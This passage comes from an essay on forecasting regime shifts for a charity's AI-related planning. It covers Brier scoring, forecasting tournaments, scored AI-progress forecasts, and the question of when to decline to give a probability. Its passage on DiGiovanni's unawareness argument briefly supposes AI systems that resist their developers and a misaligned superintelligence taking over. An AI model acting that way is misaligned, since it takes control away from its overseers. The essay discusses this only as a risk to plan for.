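Suppose the charity estimates a 5% chance that its supplier will collapse, and the supplier survives. Its survival is little evidence that the estimate was right, because a supplier with a 40% chance of collapse would probably have survived too. Researchers therefore score forecasters over hundreds of questions. Good forecasters do well on political events up to about a year ahead, and some have predicted steady AI trends closely. But they have repeatedly given low odds to jumps in AI capability that then happened.

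### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the charity gives a licensing law a 10% chance, its score is 0.1² = 0.01 if no law passes and 0.9² = 0.81 if one does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so scores from two studies can be compared directly only if both use the same version.

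The score combines two skills. Forecasters have good *calibration* if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They have good *discrimination* if they give much higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Tetlock (2015) points out in *Edge Master Class 2015* that someone who only says 40% or 60% can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use.

### Political events within a year

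From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran four yearly tournaments in which five university teams forecast world events. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts made by 743 people on 199 events in the first two years, and reports that accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate over time.

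The project assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, and the teams did better in all four years. At the end of each year it moved the top 2%, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. They stayed ahead, whereas most would have dropped back towards the average if they had just been lucky. The project then combined everyone's forecasts and usually pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%, on the theory that each person knows only part of what the group knows. The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86% of cases. Tetlock estimated that the status quo had held about 70% of the time in the latest year, so always predicting no change would have been right fairly often too.

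Mellers and colleagues also say the volunteers were 30% more accurate than professional analysts, some of whom had classified information. That comparison used a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, and it is unclear how well the market represents the agencies' written reports. A 2018 study asked readers to work out which probabilities the reports implied, and concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, objects that the readers' answers closely followed their own opinions. Such reports are hard to score because of their vague wording, which misled Kent's colleagues in 1951.

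The tournament data also show that forecasters lose a modest amount of accuracy by using broad verbal categories. Researchers took more than 750,000 forecasts from over 1,700 people and rounded each to the middle of one of seven bands, like those on the official American scale. Rounding worsened the superforecasters' average Brier score by 6.1% and their median score by 1.7%. The average score for untrained individuals worsened by 0.5%.

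A planner can now get such numbers cheaply from AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus trailed professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports probable parity on a second benchmark. But a bot's success in a seasonal tournament doesn't prove that it can foresee a regime shift.

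### Canadian intelligence forecasts

The most thorough scoring of working analysts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, took 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa had made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached a number to each one in the internal drafts, and outside experts later judged what had happened. In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score breaks down as follows:

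score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first term is the score of someone who gives every event a probability equal to the overall frequency. The analysts' discrimination lowered that score by 76% (0.182 ÷ 0.240).

The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes tried a correction that made them more extreme, for example by turning 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%. It cut the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But it also turns every 10% into 0%, so applying it to a list of possible regime shifts would remove any warning given a 10% chance, even though it narrows the average gap on ordinary questions. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction.

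In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that these scores could be compared with those of other forecasters, because questions differ in difficulty, just as the weather is easier to predict in Phoenix than in St Louis. The Canadian analysts scored almost perfectly on more than half their questions, which suggests that many were easy. Also, 96% of their forecasts covered less than a year, whereas Tetlock's earlier research had asked experts about periods that were often five years or longer. Even the best group in that research explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. A forecast made in 2026 about AI in 2031 is more like those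 long-range questions.

The Canadian scores also leave out conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the analysts' judgements, so an AI strategist can't use them to judge how reliable a claim such as "if nobody slows development, AGI will arrive by 2030" is likely to be. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that most other agencies don't track their accuracy, so they can't fill this gap.

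### Why rare events are hard to score

Suppose a planner gives each of 20 independent shifts a 1% chance, and none of them happens. This is weak evidence that 1% was accurate, because if the true chance of each was 5%, the probability of seeing none would still be 0.95²⁰ = 36%. It takes 59 such forecasts without an event to bring that probability below 5%, a common threshold for ruling something out. A planner who makes a new forecast for each of ten shifts every year would need about six years to reach that threshold, or longer if the shifts share causes.

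The Brier score, where lower is better, can favour the worse forecaster. When a shift doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025. When it does happen, they score 0.9801 and 0.9025. The 1% forecaster therefore stays ahead until a shift happens, and a single shift cancels the lead built up over about 32 questions without one. If the correct probability is 5%, the 1% forecaster still has a 36% chance of being ahead after 20 independent questions.

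A planner also loses more from missing a major event than from a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers note that the score treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, and that analysts who were wrong only once should expect no praise if they missed a world war. A forecaster can have an excellent average and still miss the one event that mattered, so a planner should ask forecasters for separate scores on sudden changes.

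### Unpacking a future into scenarios

People tend to give an outcome a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its answers added up to 73%.

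Experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* first judged the probability of broad futures, such as whether Canada would hold together or Quebec would secede, and then of more specific ways each could come about. Their probabilities for these added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, made this mistake more than those committed to one big theory, probably because they found it easier to believe many different stories.

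The charity's director might put the chance of a government taking over the laboratory at 10%. Staff then study three routes to a takeover and give them 6%, 5% and 7%, or 18% in total. The higher figure could be right, because the director may have overlooked a route. To check, the staff should also estimate the chance of each way the laboratory could stay independent. If those estimates add up to 110%, the total for all outcomes is 128%. Dividing the 18% by 1.28, so that the total becomes 100%, puts the chance of a takeover at 14%.

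Scenario work sometimes makes forecasts worse, but it can also improve them. In the American tournaments, some volunteers learned to develop scenarios and others to use base rates. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, reports that less than an hour of either kind of training a year improved Brier scores by around 10%. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all outcomes must total 100%, which Tetlock's experts had broken.

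Collins also notes that ordinary forecasters gave an event about the same probability of happening within six months as within twelve. A planner can catch this error with a quick calculation. At a constant rate, a 10% chance in six months means a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance in a year.

### AI trends

Forecasters who followed AI closely predicted some of its trends well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 survey respondents' forecasts of AI's results for the end of 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

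| Test | Earlier best score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with known answers | 2%, then 24% after a new model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, then 72% after a new model | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. But leaders choose what to promise and often leave the terms vague, so their record is harder to score than a panel's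 answers to fixed questions.

Todd's own forecasts show one cause of the error. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether the faster trend would last and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is like fitting one line through data from before and after a structural break. It is a reasonable hedge when the break is uncertain, but the forecast will be too slow if the break is real.

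In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts about AI, climate technology and weapons from 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that have since been settled. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. A planner therefore can't correct every technology forecast by assuming faster progress.

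Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A planner who uses them will get good scores until a regime shift comes, but will have no warning of the shift.

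### Jumps in AI capability

The same tournament included a clear test of how well forecasters anticipated a jump. AI achieved a gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. One event can't show that either group was badly calibrated, but the ratio of their probabilities favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1.

Three other AI questions also favoured the experts. The four results would have a combined weight of about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same advances raised scores on all of them, so the true figure is much lower. The experts' advantage was limited to AI, since the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risks, so a planner can't use it to decide whose warning of a catastrophe to believe.

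Forecasters did worse on the mathematics results of 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved 23 months after the survey. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, and had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

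Most forecasters failed to adjust even after OpenAI released hundreds of results in October. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, one week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. If 2035 was their median and they assumed a constant weekly chance of a solution, they gave the following week a chance of about 0.15% and the following year about 7%. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) also describes the proof as a huge surprise despite the year's earlier results.

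A few people had foreseen something like this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". But many prominent people make bold predictions about AI, so one of them is likely to be right about any given jump. Schmidt's success would be stronger evidence of skill if it came with a full list of his earlier predictions.

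### The November 2026 revision

In November the AI Futures Project found that its model had given low odds to a change that was apparently already under way. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in the project's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

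In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is an AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. After METR's estimate, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

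A single surprise of this size should greatly reduce a planner's trust in a model. Suppose the planner was 80% sure that the model was sound, and would have given the speed-up a 20% chance if it wasn't. After the speed-up, the chance that the model is sound is

0.8 × 0.04 ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%

This assumes that METR's estimate is right. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the speed-up was only 1.3 times, the part due to AI could be at most 1.3 times, which would have been easier to reconcile with the August forecast.

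The project also had trouble deciding what to believe next. When it kept only the runs of its old model that matched the new estimate, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The project could not say with confidence why the old model had been wrong, so nobody knew which of its parts would still work after the change.

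*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thought people should have made a large part of this change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. If so, closer attention to public evidence would have helped more than adjusting the model again.

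### Politics and business

*AI 2027* predicted trends more accurately than politics. By August 2026 AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, according to Lifland and colleagues. For 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Revenue later exceeded the forecast by much more. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

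The scenario also had the Chinese government bring the country's leading AI researchers together in one centralised national project in 2026. That has not happened. Since the scenario did not include a probability for this, nobody can say how large the error was. A 20% forecast would have scored 0.04 and an 80% forecast 0.64.

Forecasters in Epoch AI's survey also did worse on business and public opinion than on most of the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. A regime shift can also remove the thing a forecast is about. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped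 that category in April, so nobody could score the answers.

Nobody seems to have published a scored set of forecasts about AI laws. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of other political events, including some that would have changed the rules for a whole country. Tetlock recalls that before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, bookmakers' odds came fairly close to even, while the superforecasters mostly stayed at about a 15% chance of independence. Scotland voted to remain in the United Kingdom. One vote proves little. The superforecasters also had a useful precedent in Quebec, whose voters had twice rejected a similar break.

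Predictions of company failure have a much longer record outside AI. In 1968 the finance professor Edward Altman published a formula that predicts bankruptcy from a company's accounts. On a sample of 66 manufacturers, half of which had gone bankrupt, it classified 95% correctly one year ahead. It identified only 72% of the failures two years ahead. Even a good formula produces many false alarms when failure is rare. If 20 companies in 1,000 fail, and the formula identifies 94% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the rest, only about 19 of its 48 warnings are correct.

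Credit-rating agencies have followed thousands of companies for decades, which gives them enough data to distinguish between small probabilities. Companies that Standard & Poor's rates BB have defaulted at roughly 0.6% a year, and those it rates B at roughly 3%. These figures also depend on the old regime. Before the 2008 crisis, the agency estimated that bundles of mortgage debt with its top rating had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28% of them defaulted, as Nate Silver recounts in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012).

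### Which of the three shifts suits numbers best

Of the three examples, such numbers have been most accurate for the collapse of a company, provided that it publishes accounts and has many peers. Most AI start-ups at least have many peers, but the leading laboratories have few.

Sudden regulation comes second. Forecasters can probably give a useful probability that a specific bill will pass, or that an earlier export rule will be repeated, within the next year. They have not shown similar skill at forecasting regulation five years ahead or orders without precedent.

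Numerical forecasts have been least accurate for jumps in AI capability. Low probabilities are especially suspect, because superforecasters gave the olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and the probability of the speed-up that METR reported was under 4% in Kokotajlo's model. People write more about surprises than about jumps that never came, which may exaggerate the pattern, but the tournament's organisers chose the olympiad question three years before anyone knew the answer. A planner who receives a 2% forecast for a capability jump should therefore check whether the plan would still make sense at 10% or 20%.

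## When to refuse a number

Poor accuracy is one reason to distrust a probability for a regime shift. Some critics go further and argue that nobody should give a probability for certain events, because they think any number would lack an adequate basis. Scenario planners also avoid probabilities, but mostly for practical reasons, such as the risk that managers will plan only for the most likely scenario.

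### Extinction risk and public policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. A bare number isn't one. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence.
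2. A forecaster can justify a number by counting similar cases, by deriving it from a theory, or by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts.
3. There are no similar cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
4. There is no adequate theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, but AI risk depends on technology and politics.
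5. There is no useful record. Skill at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to extinction, and scores can't expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks.

A thought experiment supports the claim about scores. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. You would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score. Even with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, you would need about a hundred million.

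Estimates of extinction risk vary enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

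One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and that claim needs evidence too. A government that adopts only policies that would be justified at a negligible risk is acting as if the risk were negligible. It would reject a policy that a 1% risk would justify, although by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account nobody can know that the risk is lower than that. They answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof, which is a defensible political principle but not a reason to think the risk is small.

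Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules give unsure forecasters an incentive to report the high end of their range. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, reporting the average, about 1%, gets the best expected score. That may look like exaggeration to someone who thinks 0.01% is right, but a planner needs the average to calculate an expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor would also trust superforecasters over AI experts, but the experts have done better on the tournament's AI questions settled so far.

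Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private planners, and that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. Their three tests still show for which regime shifts a forecaster has a basis for giving a number.

| Event | Similar cases | Theory | Record of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | None | None | None possible |
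| A government halts all large training runs | Only borrowed ones, such as aircraft groundings | None | None |
| AI capability jumps a year ahead of trend | A few, and the rate depends on what you count | Scaling formulas, which assume no jump | Poor |
| The US tightens an existing chip rule | Earlier rules | None | Good for political events within a year |
| An AI start-up fails | Hundreds of start-ups | Formulas based on company accounts | Decades of credit ratings |

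The argument is therefore a strong reason to refuse a number for an unprecedented halt, but only a weak reason to refuse one for a start-up's collapse. Predicted dates for AGI are also unreliable. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions.

The size of the loss matters too. If the charity mistook a one-in-a-million threat to its $2.5 million reserve for a 1% threat, it would overestimate its expected loss by about $25,000. A government that made the same mistake about the risk of extinction might restructure its economy in response.

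### When the evidence fits many numbers

A planner may have some evidence, but not enough to choose between 10% and 40%. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, described a choice that shows why this matters. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball, and can win $100 on one bet from each pair:

- red, or black
- red or yellow, or black or yellow

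Many people choose red from the first pair and black or yellow from the second. No single probability for black can explain both choices. Preferring red to black means black has less than a one in three chance. The chance of black or yellow is exactly two in three, so preferring it to red or yellow means yellow also has less than a one in three chance. But the chances of black and yellow must add up to two in three, so they can't both be below one in three.

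These people are avoiding bets whose odds they don't know. Their choices make sense if they consider a range of probabilities for black, from zero to two in three, and judge each bet by its worst case. Red guarantees a one in three chance, while black might have none. Black or yellow guarantees two in three, while red or yellow might offer only one in three. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) treats this as a matter of degree, where the more severe the uncertainty, the less precise the probabilities people can form.

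In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue that in most important decisions people can't list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities, and should start by asking "What is going on here?" Policy analysts use a similar concept, deep uncertainty, for situations in which the parties don't know, or can't agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. One of Kay and King's examples is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. President Obama's advisers gave estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranging from 40% or lower to 95%. Obama said the numbers disguised uncertainty, called the odds about fifty-fifty and ordered the raid.

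This example supports refusing numbers less than it seems to. If the raid was worth ordering even at 40%, the advisers' disagreement didn't matter, and the president could know that only by checking the decision against their range of estimates.

The usual defence of single probabilities is that every choice implies odds, and that inconsistent odds lose money. Suppose the charity's research team thinks there is a 60% chance of a strict licensing law, so it pays $60,000 for preparations that are worth $100,000 if the law passes and nothing otherwise. The fundraising team thinks there is a 50% chance of no law, so it pays $50,000 for a campaign that is worth $100,000 only if the law doesn't pass. Each price is fair by that team's estimate, but the charity has spent $110,000 and will get $100,000 of value whether or not the law passes. A bookmaker who knew both estimates could keep selling the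 charity such pairs. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this kind of argument in the 1920s and 1930s to show that a person's probabilities should be consistent.

The argument shows that the chances of a law and no law must add up to 100%, but not that the charity must name a single figure, because the charity can also refuse a bet. Suppose it puts the chance of a law between 20% and 70%. It would pay at most $20,000 for the preparations and at most $30,000 for the campaign. If it bought both, it would spend at most $50,000 for a certain $100,000, so nobody could trap it into a sure loss.

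Refusing to give a number can mean missing a certain gain, as the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out in 2010. One offer gains the charity $15,000 if the law passes and loses $10,000 if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. At 20% the first offer has an expected loss of $5,000, and at 70% the second has an expected loss of $2,500. A cautious charity might therefore refuse both, even though together they bring in $5,000 for certain. A charity that sees both offers at once can avoid this mistake, since the pair makes money at every probability in its range. If the offers come one at a time, it may not know to expect the second.

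A planner also can't refuse every bet. The charity has to choose a size for its reserve, and not renewing a lease is as much a decision as renewing it. With a range, the charity still needs a rule for choosing, and always preparing for the worst case can be expensive. If it puts the chance of its supplier's collapse between 1% and 13% and judges a hedge by the worst case, it will pay as much for the hedge as if it were sure the chance was 13%. A range represents weak evidence more accurately than a single figure, but it helps with a decision only if it is narrow enough to rule out an option.

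### Possibilities nobody has conceived

In the 1920s, Australian officials considered releasing a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The moth ate the cactus, and the cactus retreated. But a planner who asked only whether the moth would eat the cactus would have missed the possibility that it might also eat native plants and become a pest, and some of Australia's other releases ended badly. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson use a simplified version of this case in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) to introduce "limited awareness", which means leaving out possibilities that matter to a decision.

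Many philosophers conclude that nobody can give a sensible probability to the catch-all. To estimate how probable a possibility is, you have to compare it with the evidence, which you can't do without knowing what it is. You know only that the catch-all is none of the things on your list. Any figure for it would therefore be arbitrary, and so would the figures for the listed possibilities, because they must add up to the remaining probability.

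Steele and Stefánsson accept part of this. They doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world could be. But people often suspect they have missed something, and Steele and Stefánsson think a planner can give a probability to that narrower possibility. Their example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer the plan in every future they have considered and still reject it, because something unforeseen could go badly wrong.

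The same reasoning applies to a contract. Suppose an exclusive five-year deal with one AI supplier would save the charity $100,000 in every future its director has listed, and the director gives unlisted futures a 10% chance. The deal is worth refusing if the average loss in those unlisted futures is above $900,000, since 0.9 × $100,000 = 0.1 × $900,000. The director can therefore reasonably refuse a deal that saves money in every listed future.

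Discovering a new possibility can also change the old estimates in ways no formula predicts. Suppose the director gives the supplier a 90% chance of continuing its service and a 10% chance of going bankrupt. Then a colleague points out that a larger company might buy the supplier and close the service, and gives this a 10% chance. A popular rule is to keep the old ratio of nine to one, which gives 81% and 9%. But buyers often take over companies in financial trouble, so the chance of bankruptcy should fall by more than one point, perhaps leaving 85% and 5%. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality imposes no general rule of this kind. A planner who adds a shift to the list should therefore reconsider the other estimates, not just scale them down.

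They do defend a rule for planners who can predict how their estimates will change. If the director expects next year's discoveries to raise the estimated chance of losing the supplier from 5% to 8% on average, the estimate should be 8% today.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes much further and argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, over the whole future, can rarely say which of two strategies is better. Even a possibility they can name, such as "misaligned superintelligence takes over", covers many different futures, and the evidence doesn't settle how to weight them. One reasonable set of weights might give 0.8 to one version and 0.2 to another, and a second set might reverse them. If a strategy gains 10 units of value in the first version and loses 10 in the second, its expected value is +6 under the first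 set and −6 under the second. DiGiovanni would call one strategy better than another only if it does better under every reasonable set, and thinks that almost no comparison passes this test once the catch-all is included.

The possibilities people have thought of are also a biased sample. People who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, and everyone depends on what they happen to read and who they talk to. DiGiovanni applies this to research on controlling AI systems that may resist their developers. In an illustration with deliberately rough numbers, such research could do anything from lowering the chance of AI taking over and colonising space by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1. It might raise the chance by making companies complacent, for example.

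The best reply is that you can know a lot about a possibility without knowing what it is. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, imagines someone who receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the book is probably neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can likewise be confident that a theory nobody has written yet will replace today's. De Canson adds that listed possibilities can be just as hard to judge. A person with no training in physics can name two rival theories and still have no idea which is more likely.

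For a planner, the equivalent evidence is how often past surprises were missing from the list. DiGiovanni's point about biased samples is a good reason to widen an estimate based on that count. Suppose the charity's history suggests a 10–13% chance of an unlisted shift within three years, and the charity widens this to 3–25%. Even if such a shift wiped out the whole $2.5 million reserve, the expected loss would be $75,000 to $625,000. That range is wide, but the charity can reasonably conclude that it should neither ignore unlisted shifts nor spend its whole budget guarding against them.

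The reserve caps this loss for the charity. Someone trying to improve the whole future has no such cap, so one unforeseen consequence could outweigh everything they have counted. DiGiovanni accepts that people can usually be precise enough to choose when their goals are local. So the argument is a serious problem for some philanthropists but a minor one for an organisation that wants to survive until 2030.

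### Forecasts that change the event

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how a forecast can change the probability it estimates. If decision-makers believe a warning and act on it, for example by passing a law that prevents the disaster, the warning turns out to be wrong.

Suppose the chance of a major AI accident next year would be 30% if nobody issued a warning, and lawmakers respond to a published forecast by reducing the risk by half of the figure they read:

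actual chance = 30% − 0.5 × published forecast

If the forecaster publishes 30%, the actual chance falls to 15%. If the forecaster publishes 15%, lawmakers relax and the chance rises to 22.5%. But a forecast of 20% produces a chance of 20%. One reader of the essay pointed out that such a stable forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast lead to only small changes in the outcome.

Governments don't always respond to forecasts gradually. Suppose parliament will pass an emergency law only if the published forecast reaches 25%, and the chance of the event is 30% without the law and 5% with it. Then no published forecast can be right, because any number below 25% is too low and any number of 25% or more is too high.

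Other forecasts help to bring about what they predict. Suppose customers stay with an AI supplier if analysts put its chance of collapse below 20%, and it then has a 5% chance of failing. If analysts put the chance at 20% or higher, customers leave and the chance of failure rises to 60%. Forecasts of 5% and 60% would both be accurate, so whoever publishes the forecast partly decides whether the supplier survives. This effect can also be useful. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's Law, an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, became a target for the whole industry because every firm expected to fall behind if it missed that target.

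The essay's remedy is a pair of conditional forecasts, such as "30% if no new law passes, and 5% if parliament passes this one". Neither figure changes when lawmakers react, and the gap between them shows what the law would achieve. A single all-things-considered figure can hide the law's effect. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If engineers were sure to deflect it, the chance of a collision would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection.

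The same reader thought this was difficult to apply to AI. Astronomers can easily describe a world in which nobody deflects the asteroid, but AI development without safety measures is much harder to describe, because companies routinely make their systems more controllable to build a product people will buy. A forecaster therefore has to say exactly which response the condition excludes.

Most planners can avoid the problem by keeping the figure private. If a charity that spends $5 million a year puts a number in its own budget papers, it won't influence parliament or start a run on its supplier. The argument applies mainly to governments, large investors and well-known forecasters.

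### A test for planners

A planner can use four questions to decide whether to give a number:

1. *Could a stranger check whether the event happened?* If not, refuse until you have a definition, and make sure it covers the harm you are worried about. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in three subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast and thought it meant little for policy. You can define even an unlisted shift by its effect, for example "something missing from our risk list forces us to redo the budget".
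2. *Is there any class of similar cases, even a borrowed one?* If two classes give very different answers, report the range between them. If there is none, a number expresses only your starting belief, and you should say so.
3. *Would your decision change within the plausible range?* If the charity puts the chance of its supplier's collapse between 1% and 13%, and testing a second supplier is worthwhile at anything above 0.5%, it can start testing without settling on a figure. If testing is worthwhile only above 5%, the figure deserves more work.
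4. *Will readers misuse it?* Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this about a thousand times too high for that label. If readers are likely to misjudge a figure, put the expected loss beside it. If publishing could change the event, give conditional forecasts or keep the figure internal.

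| Possible shift | What decides the matter for the charity | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Its supplier stops serving it | Many start-ups have failed, and the size of the reserve depends on the risk | A range, with its inputs |
| A government halts new training runs | Current models would keep working, so the charity's plan hardly changes | No number, and a response on a separate track |
| "A sudden leap in AI" | Nobody could check it | No number until someone defines it |
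| An unlisted shift | The charity's past surprises give a rough rate | A wide range, used only to set the reserve |

The hardest case is when a decision depends on a probability and there are no similar cases from which to estimate it. A government considering strict limits on AI because of extinction risk is in this position. Refusing a number doesn't make its decision easier, because whatever it does will suit some probabilities and not others. It can at least publish the range of estimates and the reasons for them, and say at what level of risk it would have chosen differently.

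A planner who declines to give a number should say so in writing, because readers can easily mistake a blank space in a risk table for zero. For the training halt, the charity could write: "We give no estimate because we know of no close precedent, and our plan would be the same at 1% or 20%."

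## Choosing a plan across the tracks

A planner who refuses to assign a probability to a shift still has to decide how large a reserve to keep and which contracts to sign. Often the planner only needs to judge whether the shift is likely enough to justify preparing for it. A planner who can't judge even that can look for a plan that does tolerably well in every future on the list.

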